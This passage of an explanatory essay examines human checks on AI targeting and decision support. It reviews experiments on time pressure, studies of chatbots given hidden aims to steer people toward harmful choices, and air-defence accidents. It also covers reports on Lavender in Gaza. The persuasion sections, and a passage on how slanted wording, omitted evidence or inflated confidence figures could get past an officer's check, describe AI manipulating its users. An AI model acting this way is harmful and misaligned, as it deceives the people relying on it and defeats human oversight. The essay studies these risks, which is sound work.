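Rosbach and colleagues point out that a pathologist's time pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting, with no time limit on any single one. An officer with 200 recommendations to clear in a shift is in a similar position. She can spend five minutes on a doubtful case and make up the time elsewhere, which a countdown on each decision would prevent. But she may also misjudge which cases need more time and rush them.

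In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), people playing missile strike planners matched missiles to missions, and the time requirements changed towards the end. Under pressure they used the automation more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not clearly change. Because the pressure came late, practice or tiredness may have contributed to the increase. The increase also does not show that people were more likely to accept bad recommendations.

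Longer deadlines can lead people to leave less of the work to AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 20 programmers one hour to build a small application with AI tools and another 20 programmers four hours. The researchers used recordings of the programmers' screens and keystrokes to estimate how many steps each job would have taken without AI, and what share of those steps the tools had saved. That share averaged 45% with one hour and 31% with four. The share of AI-written code that people kept, a more usual measure of reliance, did not clearly differ between the groups.

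The programmers with one hour did not necessarily hand more work to the tools. If the tools save four steps out of nine, the score is 44%. If someone with more time adds four steps of her own, such as tests, the tools have still saved four steps, but out of thirteen, and the score drops to 31%. That change still matters for a human check, because the deadline has removed work the person would otherwise have done. Researchers who only count accepted recommendations would miss this lost work.

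Stress can come from fear or responsibility as well as from a deadline. None of the timed experiments put anyone in danger or required a decision that could kill. Rosbach and colleagues say their countdown captured only the time-based part of clinical stress, leaving out influences such as poor sleep, emotional state and conflict at work. In drone work these pressures are hard to separate. Liu (2017), in *UAV Reliability and Time Pressure Effects on Performance and Workload*, cites research in which time pressure raised operators' workload and their performance fell, particularly in tasks that were already stressful, such as finding targets.

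Fatigue can set in when an operator has too little to do. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes military drone missions as often monotonous, which leaves operators tired, bored and easily distracted. In an earlier simulation lasting about half an hour, people became worse at detecting threat warnings as the session went on. An operator in that state might miss a wrong label even with five minutes to spare, and having someone else take over would help more than extending the deadline.

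## Experiments with AI built to persuade or manipulate

In most of the experiments described so far, the advice was right, wrong or random, but the adviser wasn't built to persuade. A supplier might tune military software so that officers accept its recommendations more often, or an adversary might give it an aim that officers don't know about. Researchers have tested both kinds of influence on civilians, using chatbots that argue openly for a position and chatbots that pursue a hidden aim.

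### How persuasive the models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade as a sport or for a living. Online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side.

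The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for changing minds. AI still moved opinion further than any human group.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
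| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

Among people who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI by about 21p.

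The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

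A captain with forty seconds can't be persuaded in quite this way. One of the AI's long replies would take her over a minute to read at 240 words a minute, a fairly ordinary speed. She could read a 54-word message in about 14 seconds, but the slowed AI needed a whole conversation of such messages to match a debater. So a deadline rules out the kind of persuasion where AI most clearly beats people. But it also stops her from checking whatever she does have time to read. The slowed AI made about two checkable claims per message, and two false claims about a truck could be enough to persuade her.

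Expertise may give some protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The AI's effect also faded with time, to about 2 points when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later. That fading matters for an election, but it doesn't help an operator who must decide on a strike seconds after reading the AI's message.

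The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* describes an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in December 2025. The study found that developers can tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge ones. A model small enough to run inside a military system could therefore be persuasive too.

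### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot brings an argument into ordinary use without announcing it. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the normal chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

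The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The researchers added the vote calculation after the experiment, and the 1-point estimate cannot be distinguished from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7).

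One reason for the difference is that the covert argument came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people who were meant to receive it never did. But even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert passages were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas someone might have read a covert argument weeks before the final survey. The effect was about 0.10 among people whose chatbot had had a chance to raise the topic in the previous 24 hours, although the researchers warn against treating that comparison as causal.

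Neither figure applies directly to the captain. The 1-point result offers little reassurance, because targeting software has a chance to influence her every time it recommends a target, and she decides moments after reading the recommendation. The 21-point result comes from a sustained conversation, which she has no time for.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that noticing persuasion protects people from it. People who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it. People in the open conversation recognised the attempt far more clearly (1.55 standard deviations) but still changed their minds.

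### Assistants that steer people towards a worse choice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used choices with a best answer, unlike questions about basic income, where a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. The 233 participants chose either between products, such as fitness trackers, or between ways of handling an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones, for example a product that probably didn't exist, or blaming oneself for everything.

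Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant for at least ten turns, then rated the options again. One group had an assistant that tried to help. A second group had an assistant with a hidden aim of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had one with the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Moved to a harmful option | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
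|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two product figures. The overall rate and the effect sizes in its results fit the figures in the table.)

These percentages include people who moved from one harmful option to another. Compared with the helpful assistant, the hidden aim still raised the rate by about 33 percentage points for products and 29 for emotional problems. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. That goes a little too far, because the assistant without the list was also instructed to reason about the user's beliefs and personality before replying.

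Few participants noticed the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of those with a manipulative assistant called it helpful. When asked for their impressions of an assistant that had recommended products, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive if it had only the hidden aim, and 29% if it also had the tactics. The tactics thus raised more suspicion without leading more people to choose badly. When the assistant had advised on emotional problems, fewer than 10% in either group mentioned an ulterior motive.

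The choices were hypothetical, so participants lost no money if they picked a worthless fitness tracker. They also had only short descriptions of unnamed products, so they couldn't look up a review or ask a friend. A captain whose only source is the software would be in much the same position, but one who can radio a soldier near the road could check the software's output.

In a much larger test from Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They gave the model Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in every conversation. In some conversations they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in others not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, in one task by committing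 money.

The model manipulated people when instructed to, and it changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. However, the frequency of manipulative techniques in its messages did not consistently predict how much people changed. This fits the finding that Sabour and colleagues' list of tactics had no measurable added effect. Searching a targeting system's output for manipulative phrases is therefore an unreliable way to vet it, since a system that uses few of them could still have a large effect. Results also differed between topics and between countries, so a reassuring test on financial advice would be weak evidence about target approval.

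Akbulut and colleagues measured the total change in belief or behaviour, so their study can't show how much of it was due to manipulation. They point out that honest persuasion may also have contributed.

### Moral and emotional choices

Approving a strike involves making a moral judgement as well as identifying the target. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel and colleagues gave people dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save five, along with advice from ChatGPT, which sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. People's judgements shifted towards whichever advice they read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated how much it influenced them.

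Later work suggests that people don't simply obey AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, as evidence that AI can change a person's moral stance. This influence may not be unique to machines, since the cadets in the exercise by Tossell and colleagues responded to a robot's moral advice much as they did to a person's.

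In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, a manipulative assistant with a hidden aim increased harmful choices almost as much in emotional cases as in product cases, compared with a helpful assistant. The paper's standardised effect size is the same for both (0.68). Participants with the manipulative assistant moved to a harmful option in 32% of the emotional cases and 49% of the product cases, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust their own intuition more in personal matters. But participants with the helpful assistant also made far fewer harmful changes in the emotional cases.

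Apart from the written dilemmas, none of these choices involved killing anyone, even in simulation. The Israeli personnel were more wary of AI when collateral damage was high, but this depended on their knowing about the damage. If software understated the number of civilians nearby, an officer would lose that reason for caution before she had a moral decision to make.

### Explanations written to convince

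Even if an officer can't discuss a recommendation, she may see a few sentences explaining it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such text. The lead author works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were ordinary people online. They used a table of facts to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Like the captain, they saw an AI prediction before answering, and it was right about 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

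None of the explanations detectably changed people's accuracy. The neutral ones made people follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did. The extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. If so, a plain explanation may influence an officer more than an insistent one.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues then examined why extra reliance on a fairly accurate AI had not improved the results. Much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling the AI's good predictions from its bad ones. About 30% of the people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

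The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The researchers started timing only once the full explanation had appeared, so the measured delay doesn't include the time the text took to appear. Someone with forty seconds to decide is worse off with an explanation that takes longer to deal with and doesn't improve her accuracy.

These explanations were honest in that they always supported the AI's actual prediction. The researchers left deceptive explanations for later work, partly for ethical reasons. They cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

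### When several advisers agree

A headquarters might run several AI systems and treat their agreement as confirmation. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how such agreement affects people. They recruited 348 online workers to predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. Participants answered, read predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, then answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

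With three AIs, people were about twice as likely to give up their own answer when the panel was unanimous.

| With three AI advisers | All three agree | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the majority's answer** | | |
| Income | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% |
| **Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
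| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Much of this switching would be sensible if the AIs' mistakes were independent. Participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time. If three independent advisers, each 70% accurate, all disagree with such a participant, they are right about 88% of the time. If only two of the three disagree, those two are right about 57% of the time. It would therefore be reasonable for a participant to switch much more often when all three disagree.

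The AIs in the experiment were not independent, however. They were simple models built from the same 500 training cases, so some of their mistakes probably overlapped, which would make a unanimous verdict weaker evidence than it seemed. Agreement among three military programs would be weak evidence for the same reason if they all read the same outdated address. An adversary could also produce agreement on purpose. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that because anyone can copy an AI at scale, several copies could create an "artificial majority", which would be much harder to arrange with human advisers.

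A single dissenting AI weakened the pressure to conform. In panels of five, one dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The fall in the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not statistically significant. When the panel split three to two, people's second answers were no more accurate than their first. Three AIs gave better results than a single AI in two of the three tasks, and five gave no further benefit.

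Making the advisers seem human had little effect. Tsuchiya and Baba gave some panels faces, names and a conversational tone, but people followed them about as often as the other panels and were no more accurate. A robot's appearance also made little difference in the drone experiment.

### What appears first

An AI summary often sits above the material it summarises, so people read it first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order matters. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying a friend four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the product description, followed by an AI summary and a set of customer reviews in either order. The researchers had rewritten the summaries to give each product a favourable and an unfavourable version.

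In the researchers' model, a summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after. Unfavourable summaries had more influence than favourable ones. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

The summary had less influence when participants read it second, but the reviews kept their influence. Order alone can't fully explain this. People know less about a product when they read the first source, so it should influence them more, but that would apply to the reviews too. It seems more likely that participants treated the reviews as evidence and the summary as a convenient substitute for it. If officers behave similarly, raw video could correct a misleading label, provided they look at it properly, which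 a deadline makes less likely. In the alien puzzles, too, people under time pressure matched bad advice more often when they saw it first.

Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had moved their ratings more. The opposite mistake occurred in only about 5%. If an army asks its officers how much they rely on the software, they may therefore sincerely underestimate it.

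### What can still influence a decision made in seconds

Wording, order and omission can all affect someone who has no time for a conversation. Suppose the software has one report that the truck left a weapons depot an hour ago and another that it delivers milk to the village every evening. If it displays only the depot report, the captain could verify every word on the screen and find nothing wrong. Leaving out a dissenting system's verdict would work the same way, by removing the disagreement that made Tsuchiya and Baba's participants more careful. The captain can discover an omission only with information from outside the software.

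A displayed confidence figure takes even less time to read. Wang and colleagues cite research in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust in it, but this benefit depends on the figure being accurate. A captain who is right 70% of the time should keep her own answer when she disagrees with software that is right only 60% of the time at dusk. But if the screen shows 91% and she believes it, she will calculate that the software is right in 81% of disagreements and accept its answer. She will have reasoned correctly from a false figure. An officer who ignored confidence figures would be safer from this kind of manipulation, but she would lose a useful guide whenever the figures were accurate.

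Small effects could also add up. Suppose an officer reviews 200 recommendations per shift, 20 of which are wrong, and she normally approves 4 of the wrong ones. If slanted wording and selective evidence led her to approve 5 instead, she would probably not notice the change, and neither would a commander who looked at her overall approval rate.

These examples describe what could happen. The experiments do not show how large the effects would be in a headquarters, because most of them measured opinions or everyday choices. An officer also has training, orders and perhaps colleagues to consult, and she may have good reason to distrust a screen when an enemy is trying to deceive her.

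### The experiment nobody seems to have done

None of these studies combines a manipulative AI, trained operators and a deadline, though several combine two of the three. There may be no published experiment that combines them all.

| | AI argues for a preset answer | Trained participants | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
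| Shaw and Nave | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

Shaw and Nave came closest to testing deception under time pressure. Participants did not follow the assistant's wrong answers more often when they had a deadline. But the assistant did not adapt its arguments to each person, and the participants were members of the public solving puzzles.

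A deadline could make manipulation more or less effective. It leaves less time for argument, and the slowed AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments needed that time to match a debater. It also leaves the operator less time to look for missing evidence or compare the label with the video. The effect probably depends on the method, with long arguments becoming less effective and false confidence figures more effective.

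An experiment on this could be run with a few dozen officers. Suppose officers approve 20% of recommendations that are wrong by accident and 30% of wrong recommendations that the software was built to make convincing. Researchers would need about 290 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which 29 officers could supply by judging ten of each. They would need somewhat more in practice, because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble one another. Testing whether a deadline widens the gap would take several times as many decisions.

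Ethics limits how realistic the test can be. Akbulut and colleagues say researchers can't justify causing real harm to participants, and Sabour and colleagues screened out vulnerable people and explained the deception afterwards. Officers in a simulator could receive the same protection. Like the Australian cadets, they would have to know beforehand that some recommendations might be wrong, and this could make them more suspicious than on an ordinary shift.

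## Investigations of air-defence accidents and a false missile alarm

Accident investigations describe crews who answered to a commander and feared for their lives, conditions that the experiments mostly left out. The best-documented cases involve air-defence systems from the 1980s and 1990s, which applied programmed rules rather than learning from data as current AI does. Their crews still had to decide within minutes whether to believe what a machine showed them.

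### A British Tornado, March 2003

Early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed the rules for self-defence.

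The Patriot crew's identification query added very little as a check, because the software had already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the Patriot crew and the software both relied on the same missing reply.

The crew had almost no other information to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, though the Tornado might not have responded to it either if its transponder had no power.

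The crew could have waited, and the inquiry concluded that the software would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have put the crew's own lives at risk if the system's classification was correct.

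### An American F-18, after the Army added a human check

Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by giving people more control. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

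Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. The new procedure had put the officer in control of the last step before a launch, but Hawley thinks he either didn't know that his order would cause one or forgot it under pressure.

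An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight when, in its view, he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias and argues that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

### What analysts blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The encrypted friend-or-foe query performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not share information well, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks much better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

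Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. The shootdowns amounted to only one for every 20,500 sorties, but they made up 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. A crew that knew only how rarely the software mistook an aircraft for a missile would have trusted a missile symbol far too much.

Hawley puts more of the blame on the Army. Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where fewer objects could be mistaken for a target. Early studies advised against using it for ordinary air defence, and the Army's first guidance prohibited it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army became complacent and relied on the automatic mode. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his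 criticism is not based only on hindsight.

*Machine Failing* (2024) looks further back, to how the military buys software, and argues that contractors often hear from operators only when a design is too expensive to change. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and says the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Software also contributed to the opposite kind of failure in 1991, when a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran stopped a Patriot from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers knew of the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

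These explanations can all be true. A working transponder, narrower software criteria, a data link or a slower crew might each have saved the Tornado, so looking for a single cause is not very useful. But the explanations lead to different remedies, and telling operators to be more sceptical addresses only one of the explanations.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

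The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting an identification code consistent with an airliner, but the crew thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The mistake probably began when an operator's equipment picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s used. He had left the equipment pointed at the area around the airport, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so the code may have come from a different aircraft, on the ground. The crew then entered the airliner into the system as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room challenged the identification.

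Shortly before the ship fired, another operator reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, though his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Captain Will Rogers on air threats passed this on without looking at the readout in front of him. Rogers, who was concentrating on the gunboats, had known of the possible threat for about four minutes. He had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to fire, and now had less than a minute to decide.

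Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat this as a case of bias against automation. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues make the stronger claim that the crew rejected a correct output.

The official investigation doesn't support the stronger version, because Aegis gave the crew no "airliner" recommendation to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The system had accurate data on height and position, but people made the identification. An operator first labelled the flight "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing instructions for aircraft leaving Iran, and the crew later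 labelled it an F-14.

The best evidence that the crew rejected their equipment's data is the air-threat adviser's testimony. He said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. But this describes trust in colleagues more than distrust of a machine, and he had not looked at the data that contradicted them. The first error is evidence against the rejection interpretation, since the crew gave too much weight to a single reading from their equipment.

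Other explanations emphasise expectation, stress or display design, and the investigation contains evidence for all three. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Medical officers who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who expects an attack misperceives facts that don't fit. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, blamed fatigue, stress and tension for the false altitude reports. The large screens the senior officers shared could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended that they show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

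The way the crew worked together also weakened the check. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer responsible for double-checking reports. Three other crew members supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had concluded this independently. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, as is agreement among AI advisers trained on the same data.

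The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, identified it as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. So a crew could reach the right answer in the time available. But the Sides' crew had less to fear from a mistake, because the aircraft was not flying towards their ship.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

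*AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to argue that an organisation's rules and training shape how much people rely on a machine. Both systems have modes ranging from manual identification to automatic firing. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics described the Army's training as rote drill. The Navy had several sailors identify each radar track and taught them that the equipment could fail. Despite these differences, both services shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

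The general argument is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because it rests on a few accidents that happened 15 years apart and involved different threats. The Navy training manual quoted in support dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may reflect lessons from the disaster and can't show how the ship's crew had learned to treat Aegis. The manual also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and it hasn't given the correct reply, and a crew following that advice could also have shot down the Tornado.

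### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported an American missile launch. *Army of None* recounts that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning to be false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack.

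In later interviews Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. The system reported only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. The system was also new and he didn't fully trust it, and ground radar had detected no missiles. The radar and the size of the attack gave him reasons for doubt that didn't depend on whether the satellites were working. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such reasons. Petrov also said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false.

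Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that Petrov is the sort of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop. His decision shows that such a check can work, but it is little evidence of how often it does. Even if officers in his position caught only one false alarm in ten, a single test would have a one in ten chance of ending as his did. The sample is also biased, because a failure might have started a nuclear war and left few people to study it.

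Other false alarms went further before anyone stopped them. According to *Machine Failing*, data from a training tape and a momentary circuit failure together produced a false report of a major Soviet attack in 1979, and the United States began taking measures to retaliate.

### Time, information, training and default action

| | Tornado | F-18 | Iran Air 655 | Petrov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About 1 minute | Unclear | About 4 minutes, with less than 1 at the end | Minutes |
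| Independent information | Very little | Enough to abort, according to the Army board | Altitude on a nearby readout; a second ship | Ground radar; small size of the attack |
| Training or expectation | Trust the system and fire early | The same, with a new standby procedure | Rely on the team; expect an Iranian attack | Country on alert, but he distrusted the system |
| Default action | Fire in self-defence | System fires once a launcher is ready | Treat unidentified aircraft as hostile | Pass the warning on |

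The two cases with the clearest evidence on checking call for different remedies. The crew that fired on the Tornado needed information from outside their battery, and another minute would have helped mainly because the aircraft would have changed course. On the Vincennes, the officer who needed the decisive readout had it in view and could have read it in a moment. A clearer display or a habit of checking might have helped him more than extra time.

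Petrov's case shows that neither a tense situation nor a default in favour of alarm makes an error inevitable. But the four cases differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show which factor explains why his outcome was different.

The shootdowns also differ from many decisions that targeting software now supports. The crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Vincennes thought they might be about to die, which pushed them towards firing. An officer approving a strike on a distant truck is usually in less danger and can more easily wait. The accidents are more relevant to current air defence, where such mistakes still happen. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter that its crew had mistaken for a Houthi missile.

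### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the correct clue easy to find. The Vincennes investigators could review the tapes second by second, while the crew had seven minutes, during a gunfight and with a jammed gun. The investigators still could not determine what Rogers and his adviser had done at their consoles, because the system did not record it. They also could not settle how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at that height and range could still have attacked.

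The people assigning blame may also have an interest in the outcome. Crowe concluded that Iran bore the principal responsibility and that Rogers had acted reasonably. He had also given the public the first account of the incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that this account wrongly described the airliner as diving and outside its corridor. Crowe's possible interest is a reason to give the recorded data more weight than the verdicts, though it doesn't discredit the investigation, which contradicted him on both points.

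A larger problem is that investigations follow disasters, so they don't show how often crews catch errors. Suppose Patriot displayed 100 false missile symbols during the war and crews correctly held fire on 98 of them. Or suppose it displayed only two, and crews fired both times. Both cases would leave two shootdowns to investigate, but crews would have caught 98% of the errors in the first case and none in the second.

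Some evidence suggests that close calls far outnumbered accidents. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's account of allied pilots in 2003 who had to manoeuvre violently and make frantic radio calls after a Patriot radar locked on to them. Nobody knows how many of those encounters ended because a Patriot operator noticed the mistake, and the correct judgement aboard the Sides is on record only because another ship misjudged the same aircraft.

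## Reports from Gaza and the Iran war

No army appears to have published a full inquiry, with recordings and testimony, into how its officers used AI targeting software in Gaza or Iran. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, whose sources usually spoke anonymously, so a claim's reliability depends heavily on who made it.

A named official has to stand by a statement, but usually speaks for an institution with a reputation to protect. Anonymous officials may know more and speak more freely, but readers can't judge their motives. People who describe an unpublished inquiry may pass on only the findings that suit them. Outside experts who infer a cause from video or satellite images have no inside knowledge, but others can repeat their work. Many articles retell a single story by CNN or Bloomberg, so they count as one piece of evidence.

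### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the program scored people in Gaza on how closely their records resembled those of known militants and flagged about 37,000 of them in the first weeks of the war. By their account, an officer typically took about 20 seconds to approve a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and the army allowed this although it knew that about 10% of the names were wrong.

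The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. This statement is official, but much of it describes rules, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be partly right if orders required an independent examination but officers spent only 20 seconds on it.

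Six first-hand witnesses who broadly agree are fairly good evidence that the practice existed, but much weaker evidence of how common it was. Abraham did not choose them at random, and officers who object to a practice are more likely to talk to a journalist about it.

The 10% figure reportedly comes from the army's check of several hundred names. If the sample was 300, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 7% and 14%. At 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would not have been militants even by the army's definition. That definition may have been too broad, since one officer told Abraham that the training data included civil-defence workers.

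The figure describes the software's errors before human review, so it doesn't measure how well officers caught them. But a check of the target's sex can remove only women listed by mistake, not men. If officers did nothing more, they would have caught very few of the errors, however alert they were.

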